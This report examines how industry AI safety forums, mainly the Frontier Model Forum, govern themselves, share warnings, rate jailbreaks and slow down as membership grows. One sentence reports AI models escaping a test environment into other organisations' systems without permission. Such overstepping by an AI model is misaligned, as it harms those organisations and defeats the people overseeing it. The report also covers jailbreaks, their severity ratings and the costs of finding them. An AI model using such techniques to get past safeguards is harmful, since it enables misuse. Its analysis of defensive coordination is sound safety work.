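# How industry forums for frontier AI safety decide, and how their membership rules affect their speed

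## What are these forums, and what does it mean for one to be responsive?

An industry forum is a voluntary body that competing companies fund and govern to work on a shared problem. Internet platforms have one for terrorist content, and chemical and nuclear firms have run theirs for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) dates its announcement to July 26, 2023, and lists six members as of October 2026: the founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus Amazon and Meta, which joined later. All six are frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

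The usual worry about these forums is that they cannot keep up with the technology their members build. That technology is changing fast, and rivals tend to reach agreement slowly.

### Why rivals set up a safety body

AI companies build their models by similar methods, so a weakness in one company's model is often present in its competitors' models. Someone who finds a wording that gets past one chatbot's safeguards (a "jailbreak") will try it on the others. Similar accidents can also happen at more than one company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. A warning from whichever company found the problem first could have prompted the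 others to check their own test set-ups. In November 2026 ten AI companies and six governments signed a declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, on the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Cooperation also saves money on testing. To learn whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, a developer needs questions that only practising virologists can write. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, with original photographs and micrographs. The research group SecureBio built it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which the Forum's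 four founders and several philanthropies contributed. A company that commissioned its own version would have paid the full cost and obtained a result that nobody could compare with a competitor's.

Developers also fear that being careful will lose them ground to rivals. Suppose a developer holds a model back for two months of extra tests. If its rivals carry on as before, it loses customers and the public gains little, since the less tested models come out anyway. Every company might accept the delay if the others did too. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that the developers trust neither themselves nor each other to keep control in an unregulated race. It also reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks.

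A forum can handle the first two problems much more easily than the last. A company that receives a warning or uses a shared test benefits even when a competitor stays outside. Restraint is more fragile, because one absent competitor is enough to bring the fear back. For this reason, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on November 30, 2026, that only a law could secure compliance from everyone.

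Other explanations are less flattering. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) includes the view of one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who thinks that companies and policymakers sometimes found a new body to answer public worry, whether or not it solves anything. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's legislative proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. Standards that a few large companies write for themselves could raise the same suspicion. Neither point shows that the cooperative motives are false, but both are good reasons to judge a forum by what it produces and when.

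### What the bodies produce

Some bodies produce shared practice, which is voluntary written advice drawn largely from what members already do. Examples include the Frontier Model Forum's briefs on biological risk and on testing before release, and the Partnership on AI's tools and recommendations. The Partnership, which dates its founding to 2016, is a mixed group of companies, universities and civil society organisations. Its *Our Partners* lists 142 of them.

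Confidential warnings are a different kind of product because the public never sees them. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with a chemical weapon.

A technical standard has to be precise enough that companies working separately build compatible products or measure things in the same way. MLCommons, with more than 125 members and affiliates, maintains ten suites of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a system's speed, quality or risk. It began in 2018 with the MLPerf benchmark, according to DataCenterNews. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) develops open standards for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), including ways for an agent to prove whom it is acting for.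 The Coalition for Secure AI does work that falls between advice and standards, writing security guidance within an older standards consortium. It had more than 40 partner organisations at its latest published count, in OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026).

Binding rules require a body that can penalise a member for breaking them, and none of the AI forums now operating has that power over safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The new authority would write common rules for pre-release tests and safety incident reports, and certify independent auditors. The planners have not said how it would enforce any of this. The White House accord that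 six companies signed on September 29, 2026 is not legally binding. Its signatories promised internal controls and independent audits, and agreed to meet regularly on standards.

| Body | Founded | Size, with date of count | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | 142 partners (mid-2026) | Shared practice |
| MLCommons | 2018, as the MLPerf benchmark | More than 125 members and affiliates (mid-2026) | Technical standards (benchmarks) |
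| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | 6 companies (October 2026) | Shared practice, confidential warnings |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | More than 40 partner organisations (February 2026) | Security guidance and standards |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 2025 | 305 members (October 2026) | Technical standards for agents |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | 3 planning companies (September 2026) | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |

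The sizes are hard to compare because membership means different things in different rows. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are large technology or AI companies, while the Agentic AI Foundation's 305 members include a Canadian bank, several universities and the Gates Foundation. The Partnership on AI is not strictly an industry forum, since its *Transparency and Governance* says the bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies. The bodies also overlap, as every member of the Frontier Model Forum has joined the larger Coalition for Secure AI. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) names Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among the coalition's founders, and Meta joined in February 2026.

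### Where the frontier begins

Each body defines "frontier developer" differently. The Frontier Model Forum uses a relative test. It counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on common benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum chose this test to include more companies than a test limited to the very latest models would.

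Legislators prefer to classify models by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training the model. Rijo sets out the main thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California and New York start at 10^26, ten times higher, and reserve some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models are covered. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the European threshold by June 2025, and far fewer models reach 10^26.

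A relative definition has the advantage that its threshold rises as models age, without a vote, while a fixed number has to be amended. But a company can calculate in advance whether it will cross a fixed number, whereas it may dispute for months whether its model "outperforms" another.

### Measuring responsiveness

Responsiveness here means how quickly a forum notices a new risk, agrees on what to do about it, gets its members to act, and revises the plan when the facts change. Four measurements cover most of this.

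1. Time to a first output runs from the day the forum takes up a problem to the day it issues something members can use. For a new forum the founding date is the natural starting point, though it can flatter. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* says that the company had spent the past year pulling the coalition together before the launch in July 2024. A clock that starts at the launch misses that year.
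2. Time to act in an emergency runs from the moment one member discovers a danger to the moment the others have done something about it. The useful unit is hours or days. For scale, California's law gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if danger is imminent. Those deadlines concern reports under the law, and a rival exposed to the same attack may need to hear sooner.
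3. Rate of revision is how often the forum amends or withdraws what it has issued. A count of new publications is a poor substitute, since a forum can add to its library every month and leave its oldest and most-used advice to go stale.
4. Uptake is the share of members that do what the forum agreed, and how long they take. An outsider can check whether a company has published a policy. Whether its engineers follow the policy is much harder to find out.

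A forum can do very well on one of these and badly on the rest. Suppose five developers run a forum whose security chiefs have each other's phone numbers. On a Friday morning, an engineer at one company finds a string of text that switches off the biology safeguards in its model and also works on two rivals' models. The engineer's security chief calls the others. All five companies know by evening, and the affected ones have fixed the weakness by Sunday night. That week the forum also starts to write guidance on how to test for such weaknesses before release. Every company's lawyers insist on approving every draft. The first version appears fourteen months later, after all five companies have replaced the models it describes. The forum has no procedure for amending it, and only two members use it.

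That invented forum is very good in an emergency and poor at everything else. Another forum might issue excellent guidance every quarter but have nobody to take an urgent call on a Friday. Averaging the four measurements could rank the two as equals, even though they would fail in different circumstances.

### The pace a forum has to match

Whether a forum is fast depends on the pace of AI development, so measurements of its speed should be compared with that pace. Epoch AI's count of 33 models in the 27 months from March 2023 to June 2025 gives a rough rate of more than one a month across the industry, though it does not cover the past year and a half. Meta released two more models on October 12, 2026. Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable to date, built on its earlier Muse Spark family.

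More recently, on November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed, among other things, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would slow only developers who would otherwise start sooner. So Amodei, who heads a frontier developer, evidently thinks two or three months is a meaningful length of time in this industry.

Guidance tied to one generation of models is therefore fully useful for perhaps a few months. After a year, it describes models that newer ones must surpass to count as frontier models under the Frontier Model Forum's own definition. Advice on slower-moving matters, such as how a company's board should oversee its safety staff, can take longer without much harm. Emergencies can arise at any time. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption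 standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt the creation of an emergency review group.

Legislation moves much more slowly than the models do. Amodei published his first call for oversight on September 12, and as Ya Libnan points out, the next eleven weeks brought a voluntary accord but no new laws or real enforcement. A forum could easily act faster than Congress and still be too slow to keep up with the models.

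### What outsiders can see

How well anyone can apply the four measurements depends on what the forums disclose. The Frontier Model Forum publishes its admission criteria, its board members' names, its revenue ($2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025) and a list of dated publications. In its launch announcement, the Forum promised a charter and an executive board. Its governance page now describes an executive director and an operating board of member representatives, but gives no voting rule. The categories of information that members exchange are also public, but only members receive the warnings themselves.

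Other bodies disclose different information about themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI's CoSAI page links to a public repository that describes its governance and lists the members of its board and technical committee. MLCommons reports changes in its membership to the US government, which publishes them in its official journal, the Federal Register. PolicyRisk's *AI Alliance Adds Global Players, Ditches Others Quietly* (2026) explains that these notices preserve legal protections for the group's joint work. The notices also create a dated record of who joined and who left, which few private bodies provide.

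Least is known about the planned authority. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) attributes the timetable to unnamed sources, and 李 adds that the planners had not yet settled the membership rules.

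Forums usually keep their full bylaws, minutes and vote counts private. They have good reasons to, since their members are competitors and meetings may touch on unpatched security vulnerabilities. As a result, outsiders can see when a forum published something but not when it was proposed, and they cannot tell whether a long silence came from a hard technical problem or from one company's objection. Outsiders can use publication dates to make a fair estimate of the time to a first output and the rate of revision. To judge speed in an emergency and most of uptake, they have to rely on what the forum and its members choose to disclose.

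## How does the Frontier Model Forum decide, and how fast has it acted?

The Frontier Model Forum keeps its bylaws private, but a tax return, its board lists and three years of dated publications show fairly well how it works. It falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and its members' fees fund it.

### Who has a vote

The most detailed evidence is the Forum's first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024 and is available on Siviq, a website of US non-profit filings. According to the return, the Forum had one class of voting members, each of which could appoint one director. Five people could vote on the board, made up of one director for each of the four founders and the executive director, Chris Meserole. The board's decisions did not need the members' approval, so they could take effect as soon as the board made them.

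Amazon and Meta have since gained seats. The board list that the Frontier Model Forum published in December 2025 names one person from each of the six companies. Meserole is not on it, and it is unclear whether he still has a vote.

The Forum has never published its voting rule. If a simple majority is enough, four companies can approve a document over the objections of the other two. If the board needs unanimity, each company has a veto, and the Forum can't act until its most reluctant member agrees. Both rules would produce the same public record whenever the members agree, so readers can't tell from the Forum's publications which one applies.

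The directors have other jobs, most of them running policy or public affairs at their companies. According to the tax return, they work an average of one hour a week each for the Forum, compared with 40 for Meserole. The detailed work happens in four workstreams. Two cover what models can do in biology and in hacking, a third covers protecting AI systems from attack, and the fourth covers frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' written plans for managing the most severe risks of their models. In the biology workstream, experts from the member companies meet regularly with outside specialists, and three of the Forum's issue briefs (its shorter papers) drew on those meetings.

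The Forum is a small organisation. In its first financial year it received $2 million in dues and spent about half of it. The next year, after membership had grown from four companies to six, it received $3 million. The Forum has not published its fees, but both totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per company.

Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the Forum has a policy against lobbying (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum does answer governments' requests for comment, and did so five times between September 2024 and March 2026.

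At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. Neither its 2025 annual report nor its current description of its governance mentions such a board, so the board no longer seems to be part of the design. Outside experts do attend working groups, but that gives them less influence over priorities than a standing board would have. Doing without a board may have saved time but reduced outside scrutiny.

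### Three years of dates

Most of the milestone dates below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. The last column shows the time since the Forum's launch on July 26, 2023, to the nearest month.

| Date | Event | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | First issue brief, on red teaming | 3 |
| October 25, 2023 | Forum names its first executive director | 3 |
| April 1, 2024 | AI Safety Fund begins its first round of grants | 8 |
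| May 20, 2024 | Amazon and Meta join | 10 |
| July 31, 2024 | Briefs on security practices and on safety evaluations | 12 |
| March 28, 2025 | Members' information-sharing agreement | 20 |
| April 22, 2025 | First technical report | 21 |
| February 16, 2026 | Progress update on information sharing | 31 |
| April 6, 2026 | Press report of sharing about Chinese labs | 32 |
| Early November 2026 | Jailbreak rating framework, version 1.0 | 39 |

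The Forum's first brief came out 90 days after the launch, a day before the Forum named Meserole as its director. It explained red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The next brief came out six months later. Meserole had no staff for most of that time, since the first employee arrived in March 2024. The Forum began giving advice on safety practice a year after the launch.

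The Forum then published at a fairly steady rate. It issued seven briefs in 2024, eight briefs and technical reports in 2025, and seven in the first seven months of 2026. The longest recent gap ran from August 2025 to late January 2026.

Grants have moved more slowly. The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. About 19 months later, in November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second. Between the rounds, the institute managing the fund announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund's management.

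The Frontier Model Forum spent roughly eight of the 20 months before its information-sharing agreement building an organisation, and the other twelve settling the terms. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, which means that work began around March 2024, when the Forum's first employee started. Amazon and Meta joined about two months into the talks, and there is no public sign that this slowed the talks down. Since the membership has changed only once, from four to six, the Forum's history cannot show how size affects speed.

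### What members may tell each other

Meserole calls the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement", and all six members have signed it. Based on the Forum's publications, a warning goes through four steps.

1. A company finds something and checks whether it is a vulnerability, threat or capability of concern that the agreement covers. The agreement concentrates on risks to national security and public safety. A new jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon would qualify. So would signs that a particular group is trying to break into a developer's systems, or evidence that a model can operate autonomously in a dangerous way.
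2. The company decides whether to share it. Nothing in the published terms obliges it to.
3. The Forum's confidential channel carries the material to other members. The Forum maintains the legal and technical arrangements, which also have to protect trade secrets.
4. The recipients decide what to do. The Forum has not announced any duty to fix a weakness, or to tell the sender what happened next.

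Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on how criminals and states were misusing its models, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them. These were trials with material that the companies were releasing anyway. The agreement let members also exchange information too dangerous to publish.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They have also used its information-sharing channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both ask. The update shows that the channel works, but not how fast, because the Forum gave no number of warnings, no delivery times and no example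 of a repair that followed from a warning.

Companies outside the Forum cannot use the channel. In the same update, the Forum said it planned a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and further channels to governments where needed. Until then, a developer outside the six companies depends on public reports or its own contacts.

### The distillation exchange

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. It becomes "adversarial" when a competitor does it on a large scale and against the provider's terms of service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese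 competitors.

This was quick compared with the information-sharing agreement. Meserole's testimony cites a Google report and an OpenAI letter to Congress on distillation, both dated February 12, 2026. The Forum published its brief on distillation on February 23, the same day as a post by Anthropic. Bloomberg's article followed six weeks later. The companies may have shared information privately for some time before any of them published, so these dates show only the latest that their cooperation could have begun.

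Pooling information makes sense here because an attacker can spread its requests over several companies' models. Requests that look innocent to one company may look like copying when several companies compare records. Meserole also presents distillation as a safety problem, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards.

However, these companies had a commercial reason to act fast as well as a safety one, because distillation costs them money by helping cheaper rivals catch up. A warning that would embarrass the company sending it, such as one about a flaw in its own safeguards, would be a harder test of the channel, and no comparable example is public.

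### What competition law allows

US antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to limit competition, and an exchange of confidential information can become evidence of such an agreement. Because of this risk, the members kept the scope of the Forum's channel narrow from the start and spent a year working on it with their lawyers. The Forum spent about $202,000 on legal fees in its first financial year, a fifth of its total spending, though some of that presumably paid for setting up the organisation.

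Legal uncertainty about sharing information remained after the members signed the agreement. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. In June, 14 months after the members signed, Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. It is unknown how many warnings this uncertainty has held back.

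Antitrust officials have been less worried about safety work than the companies' lawyers seem to be. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, arguing that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said that well-designed exchanges of technical data about cyber threats were unlikely to be a problem. The statement distinguished such data from information about prices, output, customers and business plans.

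That distinction fits some of the Forum's categories better than others. A jailbreak or an attacker's internet address is plainly technical data, but a dangerous capability is harder to classify. If one company warns the others that its unreleased model can write sophisticated malware, it also tells them how good its next product is and perhaps roughly when to expect it. Lawyers have more reason to hesitate over that warning, although it may be the one the other companies most need.

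An agreement to slow development is even riskier. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a suit that four subscribers to AI services filed in September. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The claim is about the pace of development, so it would not obviously apply to sharing jailbreaks, but a company facing it may well become more careful about all contact with its rivals.

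Opinions differ on whether a new antitrust exemption would help. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and thought the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff nevertheless proposed a narrow one. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, their bill would protect the sharing of information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. By mid-September it had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill.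 The senators' proposal would cover much of the same information as the Forum's agreement, so its main effect on members might be to reduce the time they spend consulting lawyers before each warning.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating how serious a jailbreak is. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains why it is needed. Jailbreaks range from those that produce answers of little practical use to those that could give an attacker dangerous abilities. If companies rate the same jailbreak differently, they cannot compare findings, and their engineers may fix minor weaknesses before serious ones.

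The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak four ratings, each from zero to three (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*).

| Rating | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as well with existing tools or models | The model performs much as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The technique works for one action or target only | The technique works across unrelated kinds of attack |
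| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes large sums, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two ratings together measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Adding severity to likelihood gives a final grade from low to critical. The capability gain rating also limits how far the other ratings can raise or lower the result.

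Two invented cases show why. Suppose a trick anyone can find online gets a model to write a simple program for flooding a website with traffic. It might get three for discovery, three for deployment and zero for the rest, a total of six. Another technique takes a well-funded team months to find and needs some expert steering, but it unlocks the model's full ability to discover unknown software flaws and write malware. It might get three for capability gain, three for scope, one for deployment and zero for discovery, a total of seven. The totals make the two look almost equally urgent. But attackers can already hire services that flood websites, so the first case's zero for capability gain makes it less urgent, and ordinary security procedures can deal with it.

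The baseline for comparison changes as technology improves. Anthropic, which published a similar draft scale in July 2026, gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The changing baseline keeps the scale current without a vote by the members, but each rating needs a date, and someone has to rate old cases again.

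Anthropic developed its draft with partners in Glasswing, its programme for giving cyber defenders access to its models. The draft also scores capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware calls the documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that one led to the other. If it did, about four months passed between one member's draft and a version that the Forum could issue. That would be a promising way for a forum to move quickly, because members would start from a complete text and argue only about changes.

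Kumari described the framework in *Explained* on November 9, so the public has at least six weeks to comment before the December 21 deadline. The Forum will then review the comments with its members and publish an updated version, for which it has given no date. Meanwhile, it is testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. It has advised against relying on the scale for now.

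Representatives of five members praised the framework at its release, but nobody from Meta did. Meta has not left the forum. Meserole named it as a member in June, and it was still on the member list in October. The missing quotation is not evidence of a disagreement, and may only mean that a press office was slow.

### Is that fast enough?

It is fair to call the Forum's early work slow. It published its first brief after a respectable three months, but that brief only defined a term. The information-sharing agreement, part of its original mandate, took 20 months in an industry where a delay of two or three months matters. The Forum has become quicker since then, judging by the distillation brief and perhaps the jailbreak framework.

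No published case shows how long it took to get from the discovery of a danger, through an emergency warning, to a repair at another company. This is the weakest part of the public record, because fast warnings are the main benefit a small, confidential group should offer. The Forum could publish the typical delay in hours without revealing any vulnerability.

There is little evidence about how the Forum revises its publications. Five of the 18 issue briefs it had published by July 2026 have "preliminary" in their titles, but its list marks none of them as revised. The Forum tends to write a fuller document instead. For example, a February 2025 brief on risk thresholds led to a technical report on the subject four months later. The jailbreak framework is the clearest case so far of a document with a version number and a plan for changing it. Some older advice has lasted well. In June 2026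 Meserole was still citing the July 2024 security brief, whose point was that new AI systems mostly need familiar protections.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member has published a frontier AI framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This is not due to the Forum alone, as such frameworks also follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of promises by AI companies.

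Models from developers that signed the information-sharing agreement still differ widely in how well they resist known jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports tests by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. It combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, spread across five risk areas. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded 249 "universal" jailbreaks, which succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and finding one cost about $278. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol yielded none after more than $14,200 of searching. All three developers had signed the agreement 16 months earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, whose model was already in use at the beginning of the year. But other developers had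 already learned to stop these known techniques, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the gap, and sharing warnings does little if the developers who receive them can delay the fixes.

This is why the complaint that the Forum's work binds nobody matters. Three of its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently see a need for something more. They are planning a standards authority that would define how voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

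Another complaint is about secrecy, partly that of the developers themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outsiders who discover a jailbreak often have no way to report it, and that companies grade the reports they accept by rubrics nobody else can see. The new framework would address the hidden rubrics well if members adopt it, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to report jailbreaks.

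In June, Meserole argued that the Forum had built a working channel for warnings, helped to direct more than $10 million to safety research and published detailed guidance on managing severe risks. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. The Forum's history supports this argument, since it spent its first eight months largely on setting itself up, and any new body would have to do the same.

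Meserole also argued in his testimony that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a US government competition had found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database, and progress since then had followed the trend. If so, the Forum also had early notice. It published a brief on AI for cyber defence in November 2024, but its technical report on managing advanced cyber risks did not come out until February 2026, and the common scale for cyber jailbreaks followed nine months later.

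## Why might more members make a forum slower, and when might they not?

The Frontier Model Forum's own history doesn't show whether adding members slows a forum down, but economists worked out most of the reasons to expect size to matter in the 1960s, in work on voters, swimming pools and trade unions. Political scientists later debated a similar question about treaties. Some of the assumptions in this work fit AI companies much better than others do.

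### The price of agreement

A deal that would leave everybody better off can still take a long time to reach. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) traced this to haggling over the surplus that most deals create. Each party pretends to want the deal less than it does, hoping the others will concede more. One party's gain from haggling is another's loss, so the time and effort spent on it, called the decision cost, are wasted for the group as a whole.

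Agreement is harder to reach among three companies than between two. When two companies negotiate, each knows that refusing would end the deal and lose it everything it hoped to gain. With three, a company that concedes may still get nothing, because another can refuse. It also knows less about what the others will accept, so it concedes less readily. Buchanan and Tullock thought that the time and effort each member spends on reaching agreement kept rising with the size of the group, "probably at an increasing rate". Their claim is plausible, but they based it on everyday experience of committees rather than measurement.

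A group that can act without a member's consent may do something that hurts that member, which is a reason to require more members to agree. An earlier chapter of the book, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, describes a town where any resident can order street repairs and the property tax rises to cover them. Residents would order too many, since each pays only a fraction of the bill. The risk shrinks as more people have to agree, and according to the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, it is lowest when everyone must. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational member would always want unanimity. Since it does, the best rule minimizes the total of the expected harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

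Dropping the veto saves a lot of haggling. A forum of six companies that requires unanimity needs six votes, and so does a forum of eleven that decides by majority. But in the larger forum, five other companies could replace a member that holds out for a concession, so a member gains less by holding out. On this reasoning, eleven companies with majority voting may well decide faster than six with vetoes. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns that allow an exception to the local building rules unless owners of 20 per cent of the nearby properties object. Winning over four fifths of the neighbours is much easier than winning over all of them, because the most stubborn one can no longer demand the whole value of the project.

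Buchanan and Tullock wrote about governments and assumed that members could not easily leave. But a company can resign from a voluntary forum, or stay and ignore its advice, so it loses little when the others outvote it on a guidance document. The case for giving every company a veto over guidance is therefore weak. A rule that forced a company to delay a product or reveal a trade secret could harm it a great deal. A forum that issues both guidance and binding rules has good reason to use a different voting threshold for each.

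They also expected similar members to agree more easily, since each can guess what the others want. The Forum's six members are all large American technology or AI companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models for most of their income, while the other four have other large businesses. A rule that delayed everyone's next model by two months would therefore not affect them all equally.

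### Turning votes into months

The voting rule can strongly affect a forum's speed. For example, if each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, the chance that all *n* members accept it is 0.9ⁿ.

| Members | Chance that all accept | Average number of rounds until all accept | Chance that at least two thirds accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 1.5 | 95% |
| 6 | 53% | 1.9 | 98% |
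| 20 | 12% | 8.2 | Over 99% |
| 30 | 4% | 23.6 | Over 99% |

The third column assumes that members make a new proposal after each failure. If each round takes a month, a forum with vetoes needs about two months on average with six members, and almost two years with thirty. In an industry where two or three months matter, the smaller forum's delay is tolerable, but the larger forum is too slow to be useful.

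Under a two-thirds rule, size has almost no effect on popular proposals, and the slight effect it has favours the larger group, because a few chance objections matter less among twenty members than among four. But if each member's chance of accepting falls to 0.6, a forum of six reaches two thirds 54% of the time and a forum of twenty only 25%. For the Forum's six companies, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require four votes.

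Real negotiations differ from this calculation in at least four ways. Most importantly, companies' interests are correlated. If twenty members formed four blocs that always voted alike, unanimity would succeed 66% of the time, as with four members. If all twenty always agreed, it would succeed 90% of the time. AI companies face the same attackers and the same antitrust law, so on many safety questions the table probably exaggerates the effect of size. On questions where one company's gain is another's loss, the table may overstate the chance of agreement.

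Members can also redraft a proposal until the objectors accept it, so outsiders see a late or weak document rather than a failed vote. Side payments can also help members agree. A large developer that wants a common test could lend engineers to a smaller one that finds the test too expensive, although cash payments between competitors would raise legal concerns.

The last omission is that members deal with each other repeatedly. A company that gives way this month can expect a favour next month, so it has less reason to hold out. Buchanan and Tullock add that when two people trade apples for coconuts a few at a time, each exchange uses up some of the possible gain and leaves less to haggle over in the next. A forum can similarly agree on a definition first, then on a trial version, and only then on a standard. How much time this saves in practice has to be measured, and technical standards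 bodies have the longest records for doing so.

### Trust and leaks

Under the Forum's information-sharing agreement, a company that finds a dangerous jailbreak decides alone, without a vote, whether to warn the others. The bargaining that Buchanan and Tullock described therefore hardly matters here, but a larger membership can still cause delay because the company has to trust everyone who will receive the warning.

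In a group of *n* members, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to trust each other. Four companies form 6 pairs, six form 15 and thirty form 435. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum grew from four members to six and the number of pairs more than doubled. A central office reduces the paperwork. If every company signs one agreement with the forum's staff, thirty companies need thirty agreements instead of 435. It does less to reduce the need for trust, since all the recipients still learn the sender's secret.

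The risk of a leak also grows with membership. If each member has a probability *q* of leaking a particular secret, and members leak independently, the chance that at least one of *n* members leaks it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 2%, the chance is about 11% for six members and 45% for thirty. The 2% is invented, and a small company with few security staff could easily be more likely to leak than Google, but the chance rises with each added member for any *q* between 0 and 1. Attackers can use a leaked jailbreak until every affected company has fixed its model.

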